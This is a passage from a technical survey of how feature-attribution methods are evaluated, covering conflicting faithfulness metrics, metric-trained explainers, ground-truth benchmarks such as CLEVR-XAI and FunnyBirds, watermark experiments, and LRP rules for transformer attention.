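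A method's ranking can depend heavily on the measure used. The plain gradient, taken in absolute value, had the worst deletion result in the study but the sixth-best insertion result. Most of the faithfulness correlations were also close to zero, so even a method with a good deletion curve may give scores whose sizes poorly predict how much the output will change.

### Do the measures agree?

Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures that people use for faithfulness. The first, infidelity, tests whether the scores predict changes in the output. If φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input, then

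infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is the sum of each input's score times the change in that input. Lower values of the measure are better. Scores that a method has already multiplied by the input values need rescaling first, because the formula requires each score to be an effect per unit of change.

The other two measures test a set of inputs R, such as those with the highest scores:

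sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(R removed)

Sufficiency should be low, since the selected inputs should be enough to support the prediction, and comprehensiveness should be high, since removing those inputs should greatly weaken it. Suppose R is x1 alone in the small network at (2, 1), and removed inputs are set to zero. The output with only x1 is 4, so sufficiency is 3 − 4 = −1, which is very good. The output without x1 is 3, so comprehensiveness is 3 − 3 = 0, which is poor.

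Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four inputs and an output of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three lists of scores, where R is the two highest-scoring inputs.

| Scores | Selected inputs | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
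|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but its two top inputs produce an output of only 1 when the others are removed. This happens because the inputs interact, so their individual effects do not determine their effects in pairs. The model in the example is fairly ordinary, since adding an input never lowers its output.

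Shanklin and colleagues argue that this kind of conflict arises because the scores can be read as different claims about the model, and each measure tests a different one. Better experiments therefore couldn't remove the conflict, and the right measure depends on what the explanation is for.

Their case study is credit. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for credit history and card use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting an error in the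 card-use figure would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

Ranking reasons by the effect of removing each one would solve this case but fail when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter.

These examples show that the measures can conflict. To find out how often they do, Saifullah and colleagues computed rank correlations between the measures' rankings of 13 attribution methods on four document models and eight datasets.

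| Measure | Agreement with the other faithfulness measures |
|---|---|
| AOPC, area between the two deletion curves, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, sufficiency | Strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-n, which compares sums of scores with the effect of removing n inputs | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with the faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | None |

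The last two measures barely varied, so they could not rank the methods. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction and 0 otherwise, and a little noise made it 0 almost every time. Infidelity, which the researchers calculated by adding noise to the inputs, was nearly the same for most methods.

The strong agreement among the first group is also limited evidence that the measures are reliable, because all five remove inputs from the same model and fill the gaps with the same replacements. An unsuitable replacement could therefore affect them all in the same way. Other kinds of tests can still disagree with the whole group. For example, Binder and colleagues found that randomization tests and occlusion tests ranked methods in opposite orders.

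### Methods built to pass the test

If a good deletion curve is what people want, they can train a method to produce one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with Ra-NEM, a second network that reads the internal activations of the network being explained and outputs a heatmap. One training step works like this:

1. Draw a random number k and add random noise to the heatmap's scores.
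2. Keep the k highest-scoring pixels of the image and replace the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or noise.
3. Run the explained network on the result, and adjust the second network so that the probability of the original prediction rises.

The network being explained stays fixed. Using random values of k avoids computing the whole curve, which would take one pass per pixel. Møller and colleagues derive a bound showing that about 185 random points are enough to estimate the area under a curve with values between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 with 95% probability. Training uses only six points per image at a time, but the errors average out over many images.

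Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, and scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the gradient. It came first on three networks but fifth on VGG-16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Ra-NEM predicts a heatmap without testing masks on the new image, and they suspect this is why it sometimes highlights the wrong part of the image.

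Ra-NEM's lead also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. On the network ConvNeXt, it beat RISE by 0.199 with zeros as the replacement but by only 0.063 with a blurred copy. Ra-NEM still outperformed both RISE and integrated gradients with every replacement.

Optimising the curve helps someone who wants to know which tenth of an image is enough to preserve a prediction, because the method is trained for that question. Once trained, Ra-NEM is also fast, since it needs no gradients or repeated masking. On ResNet-50, an average of 17% of the pixels had to be replaced in Ra-NEM's order to change the predicted class, compared with 24% in RISE's order.

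The disadvantage is that the test no longer provides independent evidence. A high score shows that the training worked on new images, but not that the curve was the right target. The number of pixels needed to change the class is only slightly more independent, since it also comes from deleting pixels in order. Ra-NEM's scores are meaningful only as a ranking, so they don't measure how much of the output each pixel accounts for.

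A single ranking may be unable to give the best value at every point on the curve. For f = 2·x1 + 5·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with missing inputs set to zero, the best single input to keep is x1, which gives 2, but the best pair is x2 and x3, which gives 5. A ranking that puts x1 first cannot have x2 and x3 as its top two. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real models probably violate the condition under which one ranking is best for every number of pixels.

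In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to produce explanations that do well on ten faithfulness measures at once. They generated explanations with up to 14 existing methods, discarded any that scored too low on at least one measure, and trained a network to imitate the rest. They also trained the network to give inputs scores that correlate with the effect of removing them. On the same ten measures, DeepFaith had the best or joint best average rank in all 12 tasks. For ImageNet with ResNet-50, its average rank was 3.3, followed by LRP at 4.5 and integrated gradients at 5.4. The comparison favours DeepFaith because its training explanations were selected using these measures, and because LIME and KernelSHAP had only ten samples per explanation.

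Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that one explanation can be optimal on all ten measures. The proof assumes that a single list of scores gives the highest possible correlation for every collection of removals. The small network at (2, 1) shows that such a list does not always exist. With zero as the replacement, and ignoring signs, removing x1 changes the output by 0, removing x2 by 1, and removing both by 3.

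- If the collection consists of removing nothing, x1 or x2, the changes are 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is perfect only if x1 scores 0.
- If it consists of removing x1, x2 or both, the changes are 0, 1 and 3. Scores of 2 and 3 give sums of 2, 3 and 5, which correlate perfectly, but a score of 0 for x1 does not.

Training a method on the metric used to evaluate it can also hide what caused an improvement. Kavak and Wachinger give the example of DiffIG, a version of integrated gradients that uses a diffusion model to choose its paths. Its developers trained the guidance to predict DiffID, the insertion and deletion score they also used to evaluate the method. Yet in their own experiments, the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the guidance switched off. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that the benefit came from averaging over several paths, which doesn't require a diffusion model.

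An attribution method can resemble the test used to evaluate it even if the method involves no training. In *DocXEval*, occlusion scored as the most faithful method, but it used the same replacement values as the deletion measures. Retesting it with different values would show how much of its lead depends on this overlap.

DeepFaith has a further weakness that deletion tests on a fixed network cannot detect. Once trained, it produces heatmaps from the input alone, without using the network it explains. Randomizing that network's parameters would therefore not change the heatmaps until DeepFaith was retrained. Ra-NEM, by contrast, uses the network's activations, and in a randomization test its heatmaps from before and after had an average rank correlation of only 0.05.

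## Do the methods find evidence whose location is known?

Deletion and randomization tests change the image or the network. Other tests leave both unchanged and check whether the heatmap highlights the evidence the network used. Nobody knows where that evidence is for an ordinary network and photograph, so researchers use object masks, synthetic scenes and planted features as substitutes.

An object mask outlines the object in a photograph, which shows where the object is but not what the network used. In a synthetic scene, a program places every object and can keep the background free of clues, so researchers know where the information needed for the answer is. A planted feature is a cue, such as a watermark, that researchers add to the training data. If they also scramble the labels so that only the cue predicts them, an accurate network must be using the cue.

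### Object masks and thresholds

Researchers often compare heatmaps with object masks using intersection over union (IoU). They scale the heatmap from 0 to 1, keep the pixels above a threshold, and divide the number of pixels in both the kept area and the mask by the number in at least one of them.

Which method scores higher can depend on the threshold. Suppose an object covers four pixels. Heatmap A gives them scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and gives the background zero. Heatmap B gives all four a score of 1, but also gives 0.8 to four background pixels. At a threshold of 0.3, A has an IoU of 1 and B has 0.5. At 0.7, A keeps only one pixel and its IoU falls to 0.25, while B's is still 0.5.

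Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found such reversals on 500 photographs of skin lesions, which a ResNet-18 classified as melanoma or not. The table shows four of the seven methods. XRAI applies integrated gradients and then scores whole regions of the image.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
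| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its score did not change. Aksoy therefore recommends the area under the IoU curve across 19 thresholds. XRAI came first on this measure and LIME second. The measure avoids choosing a single threshold, but it gives every threshold equal weight, including ones no user would choose.

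Rankings also depended on the size of the lesion. On this measure, Grad-CAM ranked sixth for small lesions and third for large ones.

### Questions about synthetic scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduces a test in which the relevant object changes from one question to the next. Each of the 10,000 images shows three to ten simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image and a question, such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. A good heatmap should highlight that sphere and not the other objects, so a method can't do well by highlighting everything that stands out.

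The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues used two measures:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of the total score that falls on the target object.
- **Rank accuracy** is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target.

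Suppose the target covers three pixels with scores of 5, 4 and 1, and the only other nonzero score is a 2 in the background. Mass accuracy is 10/12, or 0.83. The three highest scores are 5, 4 and 2, so rank accuracy is 2/3.

The table gives average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Deconvolution resembles guided backpropagation but also lets positive signals through inactive neurons.

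| Method | Mass on the target | Mass on any object | Rank accuracy for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule with zB in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| LRP, z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
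| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The best LRP setting was the combination of rules that deep Taylor decomposition prescribes. Integrated gradients separated objects from the background just as well, so LRP's advantage was in picking out the right object. LRP had the same advantage on complex questions, where it placed 0.82 of the mass on the key objects and integrated gradients placed 0.67. But LRP-ε performed very poorly when Arras and colleagues used it in every layer, so the result supports particular rules and not LRP as a whole.

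Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the benchmark itself. In ordinary use, there are no masks to tune a method with. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but 0.27 with a black image. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend.

They also chose the best of ten ways to combine the three colour channels. For mass accuracy, the best ones squared the scores, which concentrates the heatmap. Scores of 3 on the target and 1 elsewhere give a mass accuracy of 0.75, but their squares, 9 and 1, give 0.9. Grad-CAM returns a single channel, so it did not benefit from this step. Its coarse grid also puts it at a disadvantage on small targets, and its score rose to 0.29 when the target covered more than 1,000 pixels.

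The masks seem reasonable for this network. They leave out shadows, and the network could have identified an object's shape from its shadow. But an object's colour is visible only on the object, and LRP's mass accuracy for questions about colour was 0.87, about the same as for all questions.

These results reverse the usual ranking from randomization tests, in which Grad-CAM passes while guided backpropagation and the z+ rule fail. Arras and colleagues trust their own test more because it leaves the network and the images unchanged. They suggest that z+ heatmaps may stop depending on the upper layers only in very deep networks, whereas their own network had 12 layers.

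### The right object for the wrong answer

Sixt and Landgraf checked this suggestion by training the same type of network, which reached 93.5% accuracy on the standard questions. For 1,000 cases, they compared the z+ heatmap for the correct answer with the heatmap for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with the heatmap for a different question about the same image.

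The heatmaps looked the same for wrong answers as for correct ones, but changing the question moved the relevance to other parts of the image. Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the network's architecture. The network combines the question with every pair of positions in an 8 by 8 grid of image features before passing the result through its upper layers, so the question affects the activations below those layers. Positions that match the question become more active, and the z+ rule gives them more relevance regardless of what the upper layers do.

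So the heatmaps can highlight the object the question is about without depending on the answer. The benchmark can't detect this, because the mask for a cube is the same whether the heatmap is meant to explain "cube" or "sphere". Sixt and Landgraf point out that if developers retrained only the final layers to make the network label cubes as spheres, the heatmaps would not reveal the change. The high scores may also not carry over to ordinary image classifiers, which have no question to direct the relevance.

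### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the network responds to instead of assuming it. The researchers generated images of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. They can remove any part from a bird and use the resulting drop in the species' logit as that part's true importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with such images, whereas a photograph with blanked-out pixels might be unfamiliar.

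To test a heatmap, Hesse and colleagues add up the scores within each part, rank the parts by these totals, and compare that ranking with the ranking by true drops. They convert the rank correlation ρ to (1 + ρ)/2, so 0.5 means no rank correlation. Other tests keep only the highlighted parts to see whether the prediction stays the same, or remove them to see whether it changes.

Another test could detect the failure that Sixt and Landgraf found. It compares the heatmaps for two wrong species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. One might have the same beak and tail, and the other the same wings and feet. The first species' heatmap should give more weight to the beak and tail than the second's does, and less to the wings and feet. The test includes only images in which removing the parts confirms that the network makes this distinction.

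Across 24 combinations of method and network, integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any of the networks, though the order of the methods changed from one network to another. BagNet had the highest overall score. It examines small patches separately, so a heatmap comes closer to describing its calculation. A version of LRP for transformers had the second-highest score. Taking the absolute values of integrated gradients made it worse at distinguishing species, probably because negative scores help to show which parts don't belong to a species.

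Every method had trouble ranking the parts by importance, even when it found the right area. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be inaccurate, or that one number per part may be too simple a description of the network. The second problem also affects the true scores, because removing one part at a time underrates parts that can substitute for each other.

### Planted features

A planted feature is a useful test only if the network has to use it to perform well. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared heatmaps between pairs of networks where the same feature should matter more to one than to the other, and found that some methods tended to highlight unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, counter that a network trained to classify backgrounds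 might ignore a foreground object, even if the object predicts the background perfectly.

Their own procedure removes the alternative:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph one of two labels at random. The birds now contain no information about the label.
2. Alter every photograph with the first label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours.
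3. Train a network on the result and keep it only if it is accurate on new photographs.

A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time, so the 70 out of 100 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy must have used it. Zhou and colleagues then measured the share of the absolute attribution scores that fell on the altered area. When each label had its own watermark, one at the top and one at the bottom, they counted both places, because a network can also learn from the absence of a mark.

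They expected a share close to 100%, but none of the five methods reached it consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% on areas that covered 40% of the image. A heatmap with equal scores everywhere would have averaged 40%.

High accuracy proves that a network uses the altered area, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses the rest of the image. If the watermark adds 10 to the logit and the bird's plumage adds or subtracts up to 1, the plumage never changes the predicted label, but a correct attribution would still give it some credit. The altered area's true share of the attribution may therefore be somewhat below 100%, though training would not have pushed a network this accurate to rely much on the birds.

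Researchers can also add noise inputs to tabular data and measure how much credit those inputs receive. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used artificial datasets with 20 inputs, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise. The table shows the share of the scores that fell on the noise inputs for three kinds of relationship between the other inputs and the label.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | With interactions |
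|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 30% | 46% | 54% |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters out directions in which the network's gradient is weak across the training data. Its lead is hard to interpret because the benchmark defines correct scores by the formula that generated the labels, not by what the network learned. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted every training example, including those with deliberately wrong labels. They could do that only by memorising details of individual examples, possibly including their noise inputs. Some of the credit that the other methods gave to noise may therefore accurately describe the network.

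### The watermark experiments

In the best-known success of heatmaps, Lapuschkin and other researchers used LRP in 2019 to examine an image classifier, and the heatmap for a picture of a horse highlighted a photographer's watermark. Many of the horse pictures in the training data had this watermark, and the classifier had learned to use it. The researchers confirmed this by pasting the watermark onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled as a horse.

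The shortcut was real, but the mark might have stood out in the heatmap anyway, because it was bright and had sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, released in February, tested this possibility with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained three sets of networks:

- With informative marks, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
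- With uninformative marks, half of each had it.
- In the third set, no training photograph had it.

The next table shows how well the networks performed on new photographs with each arrangement of marks. Each figure is the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

| Marks in training | Tested with informative marks | Tested with uninformative marks | Tested without marks |
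|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first set of networks had learned the shortcut, since their performance fell by 13 points when the mark became uninformative. The second set performed almost equally well in all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then explained each network's predictions for the same photographs with and without the mark. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that it receives 24% of the total. These are the average ratios for cat photographs with the mark:

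| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the ratios for the same area were between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector had a ratio of 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. All five methods would therefore have highlighted the watermark in networks that had learned no shortcut.

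Clark and colleagues compared the influences on this ratio using R², the share of its variation that a factor explains. The presence of a mark in the photograph explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while whether the mark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. They conclude that a feature's visual prominence drives its importance far more than what the network has learned does.

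The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it pools photographs with and without the mark, and training had little effect on the ratios for those without it. If the ratio were 2.1 for informative marks, 1.8 for uninformative ones and 1.0 whenever the mark was absent, training would explain only about 2% of the variation, even though it raised the ratio for every marked photograph by 0.3. When Clark and colleagues included the networks trained without marks, the type of training explained 8% to 31% of the variation. Every method also gave informative marks more importance than uninformative ones on average, though the differences were small. But a user who sees one heatmap from one network has no other heatmap to compare it with.

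The high ratios in the last column may not be errors either. Networks trained without marks did worse when marks appeared, and worst when most of the marks were on dogs. The unfamiliar mark apparently pushed their predictions toward "cat", so it affected the output. Networks trained with uninformative marks provide stronger evidence against the methods. The mark hardly affected these networks' performance, but four of the five methods still gave it about 1.7 times the average score.

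Even there, taking absolute values complicates the result. If half of the watermark's pixels score +3 and the other half −3, the mark has no net effect on the output, but its average absolute score is 3. A signed heatmap would show a mixture of red and blue, although a viewer might still conclude that the mark matters.

Clark and colleagues used default settings, which for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP meant a baseline of zero, or black. When they reversed the coding so that zero meant white, GradientSHAP and LRP-ε gave the marked area less importance than the same area without a mark. Integrated gradients did the same, except in networks trained without marks. Methods that multiply by the input or by its difference from zero would be expected to do this, because the reversed coding gives a bright mark values close to zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the mark, so the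 choice of baseline or coding explains only part of the result.

All the networks were small and convolutional. A second experiment, in which the brightness of the whole photograph predicted whether it showed an animal or a vehicle, gave similar results for every method except deconvolution. Neither experiment measured how much importance the methods assigned to the animals, so the watermark may not always have been the most prominent feature in the heatmap.

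### Do inputs that cancel noise deserve credit?

An uninformative watermark can still be useful to a network. If it covers part of a dog, the network may use the visible parts of the mark to subtract it from the image of the dog. Statisticians call such a watermark a suppressor, an input that has no statistical relationship with the label but helps the model remove noise from another input.

In the earlier example, the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) subtracts noise from a signal, and x2 is the suppressor. Gradient × input gives x2 a score of −5, while a method that detects only the signal gives it 0.

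Clark and colleagues side with researchers who require an important input to be statistically related to the label. Someone searching for signs of a disease would be misled if a heatmap highlighted a measurement that only corrects for noise. Someone debugging a network might remove a useful correction and make the network worse. They add that a model predicting reoffending might include race only to remove its influence on the other inputs, and a high score for race would then look like evidence of discrimination.

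The argument for giving suppressors credit is that the network uses them. Setting x2 to zero raises the output from 3 to 8, so a score of 0 would hide a strong dependence. The person responsible for the system would want to know that a faulty sensor for x2 would ruin the prediction. Deletion tests also give higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors, which Clark and colleagues consider a flaw in those tests.

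Requiring a relationship with the label is also a problem when inputs interact. Suppose the label is 1 if two inputs have the same sign and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Neither input alone is related to the label, but together they determine it. If the requirement applies to each input separately, neither can count as important.

The two sides are asking different questions, one about the network and the other about the data. A user who needs both answers can combine an attribution with a separate test of whether each input is related to the label. If the model uses an input that fails this test, the input may be a suppressor or part of an interaction. Suppression can't be the main explanation in the watermark experiment, because the mark received the most importance in networks that had no chance to learn to subtract it.

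### Can people find a cue they don't know about?

In most of these tests, the researchers knew where to look, but a developer who uses heatmaps to search for shortcuts usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other researchers trained networks to rely on planted cues, then tested whether explanations, including attributions, would reveal a cue to someone unaware of it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

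The watermark experiment suggests the same risk of false alarms for cues that are easy to see. A highlighted mark is a reason to test whether adding or removing the mark changes the prediction, as Lapuschkin and the other researchers did with the picture of the car. Zhou and colleagues point out that a developer who already suspects a particular cue can run this test without a heatmap.

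## What happens when the methods are applied to transformers?

Most of the tests so far used image networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Language models are transformers, which also multiply activations by one another and divide by quantities that depend on the input. The rules derived for ReLU neurons do not cover these operations, so researchers have had to add new rules. Work on language models has also led to a more direct test, in which researchers replace an internal activation and compare the measured effect with the attribution.

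### Why attention and normalization break conservation

A language model turns each token of a text into a vector, and each layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. The last token's final vector determines a logit for every possible next token.

In the attention step, each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key is a score, q_i. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

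p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ exp(q_k)

y = Σ p_i·v_i

A token therefore affects the output both through its value and through the attention weights. Suppose two tokens are each a single number that serves as both score and value, x = (1, −1). The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76. Gradient × input assigns the tokens 1.09 and 0.09, which add up to 1.18. The excess of 0.42 over the output is the covariance between the scores and the values under the attention weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives a general formula in which the covariance enters twice, because the queries also depend on the input.

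Layer normalization causes a larger error. It subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient × input scores sum to zero. For the activations (4, 2, 0), the first output is 1.22, but its gradient × input scores are 0.41, −0.41 and 0. In practice the layer adds a small constant to the variance, so some relevance remains, but only about one millionth of it when the variance is 1 and the constant is 0.000001.

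Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the gradient × input scores with the output in two transformers. In the one trained to classify handwritten digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

Their repair treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. This makes the attention and normalization layers linear, so LRP-0 conserves relevance. In the attention example the scores become 0.88 and −0.12, which add up to 0.76. In the normalization example they become 1.63, −0.41 and 0, which add up to 1.22. Programmers only need to block the gradient in two places and run ordinary gradient × input.

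Ali and colleagues tested the repair by starting from blank inputs, restoring the highest-scoring parts first and averaging the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Adding only the rule for attention weights raised this to 0.855, adding only the rule for normalization raised it to 0.907, and adding both raised it to 0.908. The normalization rule helped more than the attention rule on all nine datasets. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the attention rule alone made the result slightly worse.

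Fixing the attention weights gives queries and keys no relevance, so the attribution can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. In the two-token example, the second token receives a relevance of −0.12, which suggests that it lowered the output. But setting it to 0 lowers the output from 0.76 to 0.73. The token's low attention score had left more weight for the first token, and an attribution with fixed weights misses this effect.

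### Propagating relevance through attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the normalization rule but lets relevance pass through the attention weights. This requires one rule for multiplying the attention weights by the values and another for softmax.

**The product.** The output y is a sum of terms p_i·v_i, so its relevance R first goes to the terms in proportion to their size, as in LRP-0. Each term then divides its relevance equally between its two factors:

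R(p_i) = R(v_i) = ½ · R · p_i·v_i / y

The factor of one half comes from a first-order Taylor expansion of p·v around the current values. The partial derivatives with respect to p and v are v and p, so each linear term is p·v, and the constant term is −p·v. Splitting the constant equally between the two factors leaves each with half of the product. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same result.

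**Softmax.** The derivative of p_j with respect to q_i is p_i·(1 − p_i) if i and j are the same, and −p_i·p_j otherwise. Expanding around the current scores gives

p_j = Σ_i (∂p_j/∂q_i)·q_i + b_j

where b_j contains everything that the linear terms leave out. If the weight p_j has relevance R_j, each term receives its share, which is the term times R_j/p_j. Score q_i thus receives q_i·(1 − p_i)·R_i from its own weight and −q_i·p_i·R_j from each of the others. The total is

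R(q_i) = q_i · (R_i − p_i · Σ_j R_j)

In the example, the product rule assigns 0.44 and −0.06 to the two weights, and the same amounts to the two values. The softmax rule then gives each score about 0.105, and adding this to the relevance of the values completes the attribution.

| Method | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| LRP with fixed attention | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
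| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Fall in output when the token is set to 0 | 1.03 | 0.03 | |

AttnLRP gives the second token a small positive score, which agrees with the effect of removing it. Its scores are exactly half the gradient × input scores. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the softmax rule is gradient × input and that the product rule halves the result. In a whole model the two methods differ by more than a constant factor, because some routes from output to input pass through more products than others, and because AttnLRP treats normalization and activation functions differently.

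The AttnLRP scores add up to 0.59 instead of 0.76 because the softmax rule leaves some relevance in the constants b_j. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because softmax over N scores outputs 1/N even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. Earlier versions of LRP enforced conservation at this step, which can assign relevance to a score close to zero, and the next rule then divides by that score. On the language model LLaMa 2-7B, this produced relevances with magnitudes up to 10^15, compared with at most about 4 for AttnLRP.

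Achtibat and colleagues' derivation uses Taylor's theorem more loosely than the original deep Taylor decomposition does. Softmax outputs are always positive, so softmax has no root point to expand around. They expand softmax and products around the input itself, and normalization around zero. They let the constant term absorb relevance for softmax, but not for products or normalization. They justify each choice, mostly by conservation and numerical stability, but these reasons do not come from Taylor's theorem. Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the theory permits too many rules therefore applies here too.

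According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP rules for transformers also ignore positional encoding, which represents each token's position, and so lose the relevance that should be assigned to it. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, avoid separate rules for each operation by applying integrated gradients to whole attention and feed-forward blocks. This brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. In their tests on the language model BERT, the baseline for the attention block mattered most.

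### Which repair works better?

Achtibat and colleagues tested both repairs by setting token embeddings to zero and measuring the area between the curves for lowest-first and highest-first deletion. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles with LLaMa 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, LRP with fixed attention 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient × input 0.18.

Attention accounts for only part of this lead. Many recent models also multiply activations inside their feed-forward networks, using one signal to gate another. Mixtral 8x7B has another softmax that determines which few of several feed-forward networks process each token. Ali and colleagues did not discuss these layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the fixed-attention method by treating the gates and routing weights as constants. They then introduced AttnLRP's rules for one type of layer at a time. For Mixtral, they measured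 how often the highest-scoring token was in the passage that answered a question.

| Layers with AttnLRP's rules | LLaMa 2-7B, area between curves | Mixtral 8x7B, answer found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gates | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gates and routing | | 0.96 |

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the treatment of attention hardly mattered. With LRP-γ in the linear layers, the fixed-attention method scored 6.06 and AttnLRP scored 6.19. The choice of linear-layer rule had a larger effect, as the fixed-attention method scored 2.53 with LRP-ε.

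Leila Arras, who also led the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, and her colleagues tested the methods on subject-verb agreement, where the relevant evidence is known. In English, a verb's form depends on its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms and checked whether the subject received high scores. The dataset has about 29,000 examples from natural text, and they used only those that the model got right. The comparison also includes ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions back through attention, treating the attention weights as fixed, but not back through the feed-forward networks. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

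| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.885 | 0.614 |
| LRP with fixed attention | 0.688 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
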